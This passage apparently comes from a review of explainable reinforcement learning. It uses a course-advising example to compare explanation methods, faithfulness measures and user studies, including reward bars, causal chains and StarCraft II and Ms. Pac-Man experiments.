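| below 0.05 | nearly impossible (optional) |

Dodson and colleagues support the scale with two findings. Experienced doctors felt more confident with a verbal scale than with a numerical one. Renooij found that people attach very different numbers to the same phrase but largely agree on the order of the phrases. The numbers also varied less when people saw the phrases as an ordered list, so an adviser that uses one phrase in a sentence loses this benefit unless it also shows the student the scale.

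In the course example, the chance of passing Algorithms after Programming is 0.8 and that of passing Data Analysis after Statistics is 0.6, and the scale labels both "likely". The recommendation changes when the first figure drops below 0.78, which is also "likely", so the student cannot tell how close the decision is. The scale has no phrase for a chance of exactly 0.5, which is the chance of passing Data Analysis after Programming.

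### Why the action is good and why the agent chose it

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues raised a different objection to their own action influence models. The structural equations describe the environment rather than the agent's policy, so the explanations show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it.

Suppose a bug makes the agent pick whichever course comes first in the alphabet. It takes Programming, and the action influence graph still produces the explanation that Programming builds a skill, which helps the student pass Algorithms and earn core credit. Every link is true, but none of them influenced the choice. This explanation would badly mislead a designer, but the student might not mind, since they want to know whether Programming is a good idea.

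Madumal and colleagues address this by taking the reasons from a small decision tree that imitates the agent. This brings the explanation closer to the policy, but the tree can also be wrong. It matched the agent's action between 68 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the task. When it predicts a different action, it provides no reason for what the agent did. They also trained the tree on data collected throughout the agent's training, so it may partly imitate choices the finished agent would no longer make.

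*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses the same kind of agreement as its fidelity score, the percentage of states in which the simpler policy and the original choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{simple}}(s) = \pi_{\text{original}}(s)\}$$

Even a perfect score does not show that the tree's reasons match the agent's. Suppose the course adviser's records also list last term's free time, which is 1 after Programming and 2 after Statistics. The agent chooses the second course based on the first. A tree that uses free time instead will always agree with the agent, but the student will read that they should take Algorithms because they had little free time last term.

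In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in agents that play the open-world game Crafter. Two agents took the same action in the same state but followed different rules. To tell such rules apart, we have to change one thing at a time. If the agent still chooses Algorithms when we raise the recorded free time to 2 and keep Programming as the first course, free time was not its reason.

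Designers can avoid the second source of error by training an agent whose policy people can read directly, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. Madumal and colleagues note that such an agent does not need to be imitated. In his survey, Saulières counts 54 works that take this approach and 34 that train a surrogate policy, half of them with decision trees.

### One wrong number

Suppose the agent believes the chance of passing Algorithms after Programming is 0.8, but it is really 0.7. At the true probability, Programming is worth 8 and Statistics 8.8. The agent still recommends Programming, and a student who follows the advice loses 0.8 on average. The table compares the explanation the student receives with the one a correct model would give for Programming.

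| Kind of answer | With the agent's 0.8 | With the true 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Core credit 0.8 times; a proof that 9 beats 8.8 | Core credit 0.7 times; no proof possible |
| Reward components | +8, −4.8 and −3: ahead by 0.2 | +7, −4.8 and −3: behind by 0.8 |
| Causal chain | Programming builds a skill that helps in Algorithms | The same sentence |
| Later actions | Programming is the best preparation for Algorithms (by 3) | The same sentence (by 2) |
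| Past cases | Not affected by the agent's belief | About 70 in 100 passed |

The frequencies and the components both faithfully justify the wrong course. The frequency at least shows the student the 0.8, which someone who teaches Algorithms might recognise as too high. A student can work out the same number from a bar of +8 only by knowing that the credit is worth 10. But the university advisers who saw Khan and colleagues' system thought its probabilities would help them correct their own ideas about which courses are hard, so an adviser who knew better might still defer to the 0.8.

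The causal sentence does not change, because the arrows are the same and only the equation behind one of them is different. The Kentucky adviser's sentence also remains true, because Programming is still the best preparation for Algorithms, even though it is no longer the best course to take. Dodson and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside, calling the correctness of the model "irrelevant" to validating a method of explanation. That is a sensible way to divide research, but a student receives the model and the explanation together.

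Past records could expose the error. If 70 of 100 students passed, the result is 2.5 standard errors below the agent's estimate of 0.8. If 14 of 20 passed, the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Roughly 140 records would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The test works only if the planner did not take its estimate from the same records and stronger students did not prefer Programming. The adviser also has to show the pass rate, because the Kentucky wording, "you are more likely to receive" a good grade, would hide the discrepancy.

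Some students in Khan and colleagues' study asked how large the sample was and how the system had calculated its probabilities. Khan and colleagues attribute the second question to the curiosity of computer science students, but it was a good question for anyone to ask, because the answer could reveal an error that a valid proof cannot.

The example also suggests roughly when persuasion is safe. A student who would otherwise take Statistics gains 0.2 from being persuaded if the agent's 0.8 is right, and loses 0.8 if the true figure is 0.7. If these are the only possibilities, persuasion helps on average only when the agent is right more than four times out of five.

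### What an explanation may leave out

All short explanations leave something out. An MSE omits what the alternative offers, an MSX may omit smaller disadvantages, and the Kentucky adviser omits courses for which its recommendation is poor preparation. A causal chain omits the size of each effect.

One way to judge these omissions is to use each method to defend the action that the agent rejected. In the original example, where the 0.8 is correct, Statistics has no MSE. It has no MSX either, because its advantages total 7.8 and its disadvantage is 8. The other methods can defend Statistics on the grounds that it builds a skill that helps in Data Analysis, that it is the best preparation for that course, and that students who took it have passed Data Analysis more often. If a method can make an equally good case for either course, its explanation is not evidence that the agent picked the right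 one, though it may still teach the student something useful about both.

American credit law limits what an explanation may leave out. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the notices that lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not omit any principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One purpose of the rule is to discourage discrimination, since a lender could otherwise give an innocent reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic.

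The adviser with the alphabetical bug would break this rule, because skill was not a factor in its decision. But the rule would not require the adviser to mention free time, which is a reason against Programming. An applicant refused credit mainly needs to know what counted against them, but a student who still has to choose needs the reasons on both sides. The rule for advice should therefore be stricter and require the explanation to include any drawback large enough to change the student's decision.

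Leaving out a fact because it would change the listener's mind is manipulation. Dodson and colleagues do not propose this, and they insist on true statements, but a system that selects statements only by how convincing they are will tend to leave out such facts even if its designer does not intend it. A safer design would select content by its effect on the decision and use research on persuasion only for the wording. The system could still describe a 20 per cent chance of failing as an 80 per cent chance of passing, if students understand that better, but it could not leave out the loss of free time.

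### Measuring faithfulness

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test of faithfulness, in which researchers remove the features or states that an explanation presents as critical and measure how far the agent's performance drops. A larger drop counts as greater faithfulness. Removing the parts that the explanation treats as unimportant should make little difference.

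These two checks can give different results. Suppose an agent recommends Algorithms to anyone who has programming skill or a high maths grade, and our student has both. An explanation that names only the skill passes one check because the skill is enough for the recommendation, but it fails the other because removing the skill leaves the recommendation unchanged. Shanklin and colleagues show that established measures can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

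They trace such conflicts to three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. In their view, no measure is correct for every purpose, because the general idea of faithfulness does not specify what an explanation implies. Their analysis covers prediction models and explanations that score or select input features, but the same reasoning seems to apply to reinforcement learning. If an RDX is read as a forecast, it implies that one action will bring more or less of each reward than the other, so a test should compare the predicted differences with the rewards the agent collects after each action. A decision tree implies that the agent would act differently on the other side of a threshold, so a test should move the variable across that threshold and run the agent.

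Kim and colleagues apply the second kind of test to explanations written by language models. Their system, Faithful Agentic XAI, works in four steps:

1. A language model drafts an explanation with the help of standard explanation tools.
2. It splits the draft into claims, such as that the agent made a stone pickaxe in order to gather iron.
3. It tests doubtful claims by editing the state, for example by removing the iron, and running the agent to see whether the action changes.
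4. It keeps the claims that survive, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or qualifies the rest.

The same language model then evaluates the explanation by using it to predict what the agent will do in five edited states. The score is the share of correct predictions. The benchmark has 41 scenarios with three agents, which Kim and colleagues trained to seek diamonds, hoard items or avoid attacking monsters.

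Without the tests, the explanations scored 0.99 for both fluency and relevance, but only 0.17 for faithfulness. With the tests, faithfulness rose to 0.46. The best competing method, a dashboard of tool outputs, reached 0.20. When the language model reflected on its draft and rewrote it without running the agent, faithfulness was only 0.18, so the improvement came from the tests and not from the extra writing.

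A score of 0.46 still means that more than half of the predictions were wrong, but not necessarily that more than half of the statements were false. The predictions come from the explanation itself, so an explanation with a few simple claims may face easier tests. Kim and colleagues used no human readers, and they acknowledge that adding a fixed set of test states would be useful.

Kim and colleagues' results on ordinary prediction tasks show that a language model can score well on a faithfulness measure by using common sense. On three well-known datasets, a language model with no access to explanation tools scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 of their own system, because it could guess how a sensible model would behave. They then removed the number of previous crimes from a dataset about reoffending and retrained the model being explained. The language model's score on that dataset fell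 from 0.78 to 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. A good test of faithfulness therefore needs an agent that does not behave as people expect.

Measures that compare an explanation only with the agent's choices would not show that the 0.8 is wrong, because the explanation and the choices agree perfectly here. Comparing the RDX with what students later earn could reveal the error, since Programming would bring about 7 in core credit on average instead of the expected 8.

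### Evidence for a designer, an operator and a student

For a designer, the most relevant evidence is whether an explanation helps to repair a faulty agent. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a benchmark on this basis. They would plant a known fault, such as a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, and give a language model that writes code one explanation method to help it repair the agent. The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair recovers:

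$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off. Each method has to beat the same coder working without any explanation. Rachum and colleagues have no results yet, but they predict that at least one method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a true symptom that isn't the cause. If they are right, truth alone is too weak a standard for designers. The wrong pass chance would make a good additional fault, because it would show which explanations lead the coder to check the 0.8.

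An operator supervises a working agent and can take over from it. Explanations for operators should be tested on whether they help the operator step in when the agent is about to fail and leave it alone otherwise. A surrogate that predicts the agent's actions may be good enough for this even if the reasons it gives are wrong. It would stop being good enough in unfamiliar conditions, such as when a student has taken Programming and still has plenty of free time, so the test should include such conditions.

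Asking people whether they found an explanation helpful does not settle whether it must prove the choice, reflect the agent or persuade the listener. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings measure people's opinions and not whether the explanation works, and call for measures of what people do. *XRL-Bench* (2024) warns that relying too much on human evaluation can favour persuasive explanations.

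*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 100 people could identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing in Ms. Pac-Man. Participants were right 53.0 per cent of the time when shown videos of similar situations from the agent's training, and 34.9, 28.7 and 22.5 per cent of the time with three other kinds of explanation. Guessing would give 25 per cent. How well participants thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. When the explanation was a plain description of the agent's next action, greater confidence went with lower accuracy.

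A trial that includes some bad advice would show which kind of explanation serves students better. Researchers could invent a set of courses, plant errors in some recommendations and compare a "most convincing" explanation with a "most coverage" one. If they counted only how many students followed the advice, the more persuasive explanation would win by definition. They should also count how many students rejected the bad recommendations and measure what each group gained or lost by its choices.

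## Whether the explanations help people

Researchers have tested most of these explanations on people, though usually without planting errors in the agent's advice. They have measured whether people like an explanation, whether it makes them trust the agent more, and whether it helps them describe the agent, name its priorities or predict its next action. An explanation often improves one of these outcomes and leaves another unchanged, so whether it seems to work can depend on which outcome is measured.

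### Students judge the course advisers

Khan and colleagues recruited 37 computer science students at the University of Waterloo and showed each of them five course recommendations. Their system generated the explanations for three of the recommendations, and human advisers wrote those for the other two. Each question about the system's explanations received 111 answers, three per student.

| The student... | Answers | Share |
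|---|---|---|
| believed the explanation was accurate | 84 | 76% |
| learned something that helped with the decision | 79 | 71% |
| wanted more information | 77 | 69% |
| understood it without any other information | 65 | 59% |

The students in the 69 per cent mostly wanted a richer model that included their interests, career plans and the difficulty of each course. No explanation of the existing model could have given them that, so the figure is less bad than it looks.

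In 26 of the 111 cases, the student disagreed with the recommendation at first, and in 9 of these the explanation changed the student's mind. In most of the other 17, the student's decision depended on something outside the model. Khan and colleagues reasonably treat the 9 reversals as a sign of influence, but the study cannot show whether those students ended up with better courses. It also had no group that saw the recommendations without explanations, so some students might have changed their minds just from thinking about the advice for longer.

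The students also compared the system's explanations with the advisers':

| | Both together | Adviser's only | System's only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most convincing | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Most trustworthy | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Easiest to understand | 32% | 65% | 3% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that most students found the combination more effective than either explanation alone. But a majority chose the combination only as the most convincing option, and most found the advisers' own explanations easiest to understand. The students also had to imagine having both explanations, because each recommendation came with only one kind.

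Mattei and colleagues evaluated the Kentucky adviser by surveying 65 students in introductory computer science courses, 130 in introductory psychology courses and 10 human advisers. They all read printed advice from the system about two fictional students halfway through a minor, one with a grade average of about 3.5 and one with 2.3.

The human advisers rated the advice a median of 4 out of 5 for correctness and 3 for clarity. They thought less of the advice for the struggling student, because the system could not cover a change of subject. Seven of the ten said they would rarely or never use the system or recommend it.

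Students and advisers disagreed most about past cases. Among the students, 61 per cent in computing and 50 per cent in psychology said they considered how past students in their situation had done, but seven of the ten advisers ranked such comparisons as the least important part of advising. Mattei and colleagues suspect that advisers think a comparison neglects the individual or discourages students who fall short of it. The survey shows that many students want precedents, but it did not test whether precedents lead them to better choices.

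Fewer than 8 per cent of the computing students and none of the psychology students wanted more numbers and statistics. As far as preference goes, this supports the Kentucky team's decision to put most probabilities into words. But at Waterloo, many of the students who needed more information to understand an explanation asked for the frequencies of other actions for comparison.

The survey also led to a change in the Kentucky system. Students often asked about time to graduation, so the version described in *An english-language argumentation interface for explanation generation with Markov decision processes* (Dodson, Mattei and colleagues, 2013) can add how quickly past students reached a goal. For example, it may report that students who took Software Engineering went on to pass Algorithm Design within four semesters. Mattei and colleagues do not report the planned comparison of "most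 convincing" and "most coverage" explanations.

### Reward bars and a fault that eight people noticed

Both course studies collected opinions. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested what people had understood. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects at each decision. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged.

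The 124 participants were students who did not major in computer science and had never taken an AI course, although 78 per cent had played strategy games for at least ten hours. The researchers divided them into four groups, all of which saw the game and the score. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw reward bars, which show the Q-value of each action split into six reward components. The third also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the agent's input that most affect its Q-values. The fourth saw both the bars and the maps.

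All participants followed the same 14 decisions. At each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing its choice and the explanation. At the end, they described how the agent makes its decisions. The researchers gave each description 25 per cent for each of four basic facts it included, with small adjustments for further insights and mistakes.

Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Seeing only one did not lead to a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, the half who had seen reward bars did significantly better than the half who had not (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Reward bars therefore probably contributed to the result, though half the people who saw them also saw saliency maps.

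The content of the descriptions is more informative than the scores. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars, as had 9 of the 13 who added that it cares about its future score. But the tutorial had introduced the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", so some participants may have been repeating that description.

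They could not have learned about the agent's fault in this way. The reward bars showed heavy predicted penalties for harming allies, even for many actions that attacked an enemy. The agent had learned with SARSA, so its values reflected the random attacks on allies it made while exploring. The same mismatch was too small to matter in Cliffworld, but here a careful reader could see it in the chart. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, pointed it out.

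If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight people who mentioned the fault would come from the half who saw the bars would be about 1 in 250. The researchers looked for 18 ideas in the descriptions, and a few of these would differ between groups by luck, but this difference also has an obvious cause, since the fault appears in the component values and hardly at all in the agent's behaviour. However, more than 50 of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars did not mention the fault. Nobody had asked them to look for one, and a designer searching for errors might do better.

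How accurately people predicted the agent's choice depended more on the decision than on the explanation. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75 per cent of the people without explanations were right, so there was little room for improvement. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing. At one of these two, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that they needed the saliency maps to notice how much the agent's own health mattered.

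At another decision, 77 per cent of participants failed to predict that the agent would ignore an enemy tank that threatened an ally. About two thirds of those who predicted it had seen reward bars, which showed that another target was worth more points. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions.

### Too much to read

At three decisions, the people who saw both explanations made the worst predictions and those who saw neither made the best. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, and a participant who saw neither explanation gave that reason. Some of those who saw both tried to combine the agent's own health, the health of its targets and whether each target was a friend, and chose the wrong target.

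The amount of material helps explain this. Four possible targets and six reward components can produce 24 bars to compare, each with five saliency maps covering properties such as health and size. At every decision, having both reward bars and saliency maps added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People had to work out how the two fitted together as well as read them. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

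Yet the same group wrote the best descriptions at the end. The extra information apparently helped people form a general picture of the agent, but made it harder to predict one action in a few minutes. A student choosing courses has days to read an explanation, but an operator may have to take over at any moment, so the poor predictions are the more relevant result for operators. Anderson and colleagues suggest giving explanations on demand, so that people who can already follow the agent don't have to read them.

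The shortened explanations of Khan and colleagues and of Juozapaitis and colleagues address the same problem. But Anderson and colleagues showed the full set of bars, so their study did not test whether an MSX would have kept the benefits and removed the burden.

### Naming an agent's priorities

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues tested reward bars on a different task. They trained agents with different priorities and asked people to identify those priorities. For example, one driving agent received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent preferred, or that it had no preference.

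One study used four driving agents and 127 people, and the other used three Ms. Pac-Man agents and 159 people. Half of the participants saw reward bars beside still images of the game, and the other half saw short videos without bars. The studies also varied how scenes were chosen, showing some participants random moments from the agent's play and others moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects states where the agent's choice makes a large difference to its expected reward.

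Reward bars improved accuracy in both games. Choosing important moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only people who had no reward bars. For the driving agent with rewards of 8, 5 and 1, the two methods may have worked better together:

| Scenes | Without reward bars | With reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| Important | 26% | 55% |

The gap between 44 and 55 per cent is uncertain, because the confidence intervals mostly overlap. The bars had a much larger effect. Nearly half of the best-informed group's answers were still wrong, although the chart showed the agent's expected rewards directly.

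Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have made the task too easy, because a person asked which reward an agent prefers can often just look for the tallest bar. The agents also learned their components with HRA, whose values can reveal an agent's priorities but wrongly predict what it will collect, and the task would not expose that error. In Ms. Pac-Man, participants saw the bars only for the action the agent chose, so they had no RDX to show why it rejected the others.

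Participants' ratings did not reflect these differences in accuracy. In the driving study, satisfaction and confidence were about the same in all four groups. In Ms. Pac-Man, people who watched videos of important moments did clearly worse at the task than people with reward bars, but gave equally high ratings. The 2025 study by Towers and colleagues, which used the same game, had a similar result for confidence, which makes it less likely that Septon and colleagues' finding was an accident of their questionnaire.

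### Predicting the next move in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues compared causal chains with frequency-style statements. They split 120 online participants into four equal groups and showed them five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. After each clip, participants could ask why the agent had taken one action or not taken another. The explanation appeared as text beside the relevant part of a graph. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They received 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

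| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 | 5.5 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Frequency-style statement | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

The ordinary causal chain did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the frequency-style statement (p = 0.034). Its advantage over the statement was about one more correct prediction out of eight, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.8 points, or from almost nothing to nearly two predictions. The more detailed causal chain was not significantly better than either baseline. We would expect it to show a clear improvement too if causal content alone were responsible, so brevity may also have mattered.

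The frequency-style statement was much weaker than a minimal sufficient explanation. Madumal and colleagues used only one of Khan and colleagues' three sentence templates, for statements of the form "Action A is likely to increase relevant variable P". In the course example, a reader would learn only that Programming is likely to lead to core credit, whereas a minimal sufficient explanation would include every term needed to show that 9 is more than 8.8. The study therefore shows that a causal chain helps more than a single simple sentence does, but not how it compares with Khan and colleagues' full method.

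The test may also have favoured the causal groups. In four of the eight clips, a causal chain from the earlier explanations accounted for the agent's behaviour, though the numbers were different. In the other four, participants could work out the answer by combining several chains. This design is a sensible way to test whether people can apply what they have learned, but only two of the groups had seen the chains.

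Participants rated causal chains higher than the frequency-style statements for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. They did not feel they understood the agent significantly better, although they predicted it better. Trust did not rise significantly on any of the four trust questions. Madumal and colleagues think trust may require more interaction, or that their agent may not be a trustworthy player.

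*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a further study, in which 90 people each saw three scenarios with three kinds of explanation. One scenario was the usual fight against an enemy. In another, the agent had to rescue a missing unit. In the third, the participant and the agent each controlled part of a map and had to build something together. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, each based on 30 people answering four questions.

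| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Causal chain with a later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Building together | 46 | 50 | 81 |

Explanations that named a later action did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than plain causal chains only in the scenario where people and the agent built together. Plain causal chains did significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and that result fell just short of significance in a second statistical test (p = 0.056). The advantage Madumal and colleagues first found for causal chains has therefore reappeared only in the type of game they used.

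The rise from 50 to 81 per cent is the largest effect of any explanation in the StarCraft studies. In that scenario, the researchers asked what the participant would do next to help the agent, whereas in the other two they asked what the agent would do. An explanation that names the agent's later action nearly gives the answer. This is useful when people have to cooperate with an agent, but it does not necessarily mean that they understand its reasons. A student who reads "Take Programming to enable you to take Algorithms" can say which course comes next without knowing that Programming scores only 0.2 higher than Statistics.

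People's ratings matched their performance here. In the task of building with the agent, 42 per cent gave the highest mark for understanding to explanations that included a later action, and 19 per cent gave it to plain causal chains. In the rescue task, neither kind was rated clearly better on any measure. Satisfaction can therefore match performance, but the Ms. Pac-Man results show that it does not always do so.

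### Why the measures disagree

The table shows how the results of the four controlled studies depend on the measure.

| Study and explanation | Clear benefit | No clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues: reward bars with saliency maps | Describing the agent | Predicting its next action |
| Septon and colleagues: reward bars | Naming its priorities | Satisfaction and confidence |
| Madumal and colleagues: causal chains | Predicting its next action; some satisfaction ratings | Trust; the feeling of understanding |
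| *Distal Explanations*: causal chains with a later action | Predicting or choosing the next action | Satisfaction in the rescue, compared with plain causal chains |

Satisfaction measures how an explanation seems to the reader. A student may find the MSE for Programming satisfying without noticing that it presents a loss of free time as an advantage. A student who reads the full RDX also sees the losses and so has a more accurate picture, but may be less satisfied because the choice now looks difficult.

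Average trust is hard to interpret because a good explanation should sometimes lower trust. If the agent overestimates the chance of passing Algorithms, for example, the explanation should make the student trust the recommendation less. An explanation that raises trust in good recommendations and lowers it in bad ones could leave the average unchanged, as would one that nobody reads. Researchers would have to report trust separately for good and bad recommendations to distinguish these cases.

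A person can predict the agent's choices correctly for the wrong reasons, as can a decision tree that imitates the agent. A student who understands exactly how the agent values Programming and Statistics may still predict the wrong course because they remember one pass chance as 0.77 instead of 0.8.

Descriptions can reveal reasons that predictions do not, as the eight comments about harming allies did. People who write well or remember the tutorial also have an advantage when giving descriptions. People need to know something about the world as well as the agent to detect an error. The eight participants could recognise the exaggerated penalties because they had watched the agent avoid its allies.

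### Why nobody can rank the methods yet

Performance without an explanation varies too much for the methods to be ranked by how far each one improves on it. In the rescue scenario, people who saw no explanation were right 62 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 60 per cent that people achieved with the best explanation in the fight. In the game by Anderson and colleagues, the group without explanations ranged from below 25 per cent to above 75 per cent on different decisions. A method can look useless because the agent was easy to predict anyway, or because its behaviour was so odd that nothing helped.

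The studies also did not always test the explanations as their inventors proposed them. They left the proof out of the frequency-style statements, showed the reward bars without the shortening that turns an RDX into an MSX, and showed the causal chains with a picture of the graph. The only evidence for the Kentucky adviser's sentences about later courses and past students comes from surveys, which did not measure prediction. None of the controlled studies compared reward bars with causal chains.

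A fair comparison would use one agent, one set of decisions and the full version of each method. It would also need more people. The spread of scores in Madumal and colleagues' study suggests that a study would need about 220 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 0.7-point difference in average scores, which was the difference between the two kinds of causal chain. Each of their groups had 30. Small studies can show that an explanation is better than none, but are unlikely to show which of two good ones is better.

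### Can people tell when the advice is wrong for them?

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* tests whether users can judge if an agent's plan is the best available for their own preferences, when plans must balance objectives such as saving time and reducing risk. This is closer to what a student wants when asking "why Programming and not Statistics?" than a test of whether the student can predict the adviser's next recommendation, which is rarely the student's aim. Unlike a satisfaction rating, the user's judgement can be right or wrong. The test also fits Gyevnar and Towers' more recent call to measure what people do with an explanation.

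Suppose free time matters 1.2 times as much to a student as the model assumes. Programming is then worth 8 + 1.2 = 9.2, and Statistics is worth 4.8 + 4.8 = 9.6, so the student should reject the advice. The explanations differ in whether they help the student to see this:

| Explanation | What the student can work out |
|---|---|
| Full RDX | 8 − 4.8 − (1.2 × 3) = −0.4, so Statistics is better |
| MSX | 8 − 4.8 = 3.2, so Programming seems clearly better |
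| MSE | Programming seems to be the better course for free time, which is false |
| Causal chain or later action | Programming helps with Algorithms, but not by how much |
| Past pass rates | Nothing about free time |

A prediction test would not detect these differences, because the agent recommends Programming whichever explanation the student reads. The test should also include students whose priorities match the model's and who ought to accept the advice. Otherwise an explanation could score well just by making every student distrust the advice.
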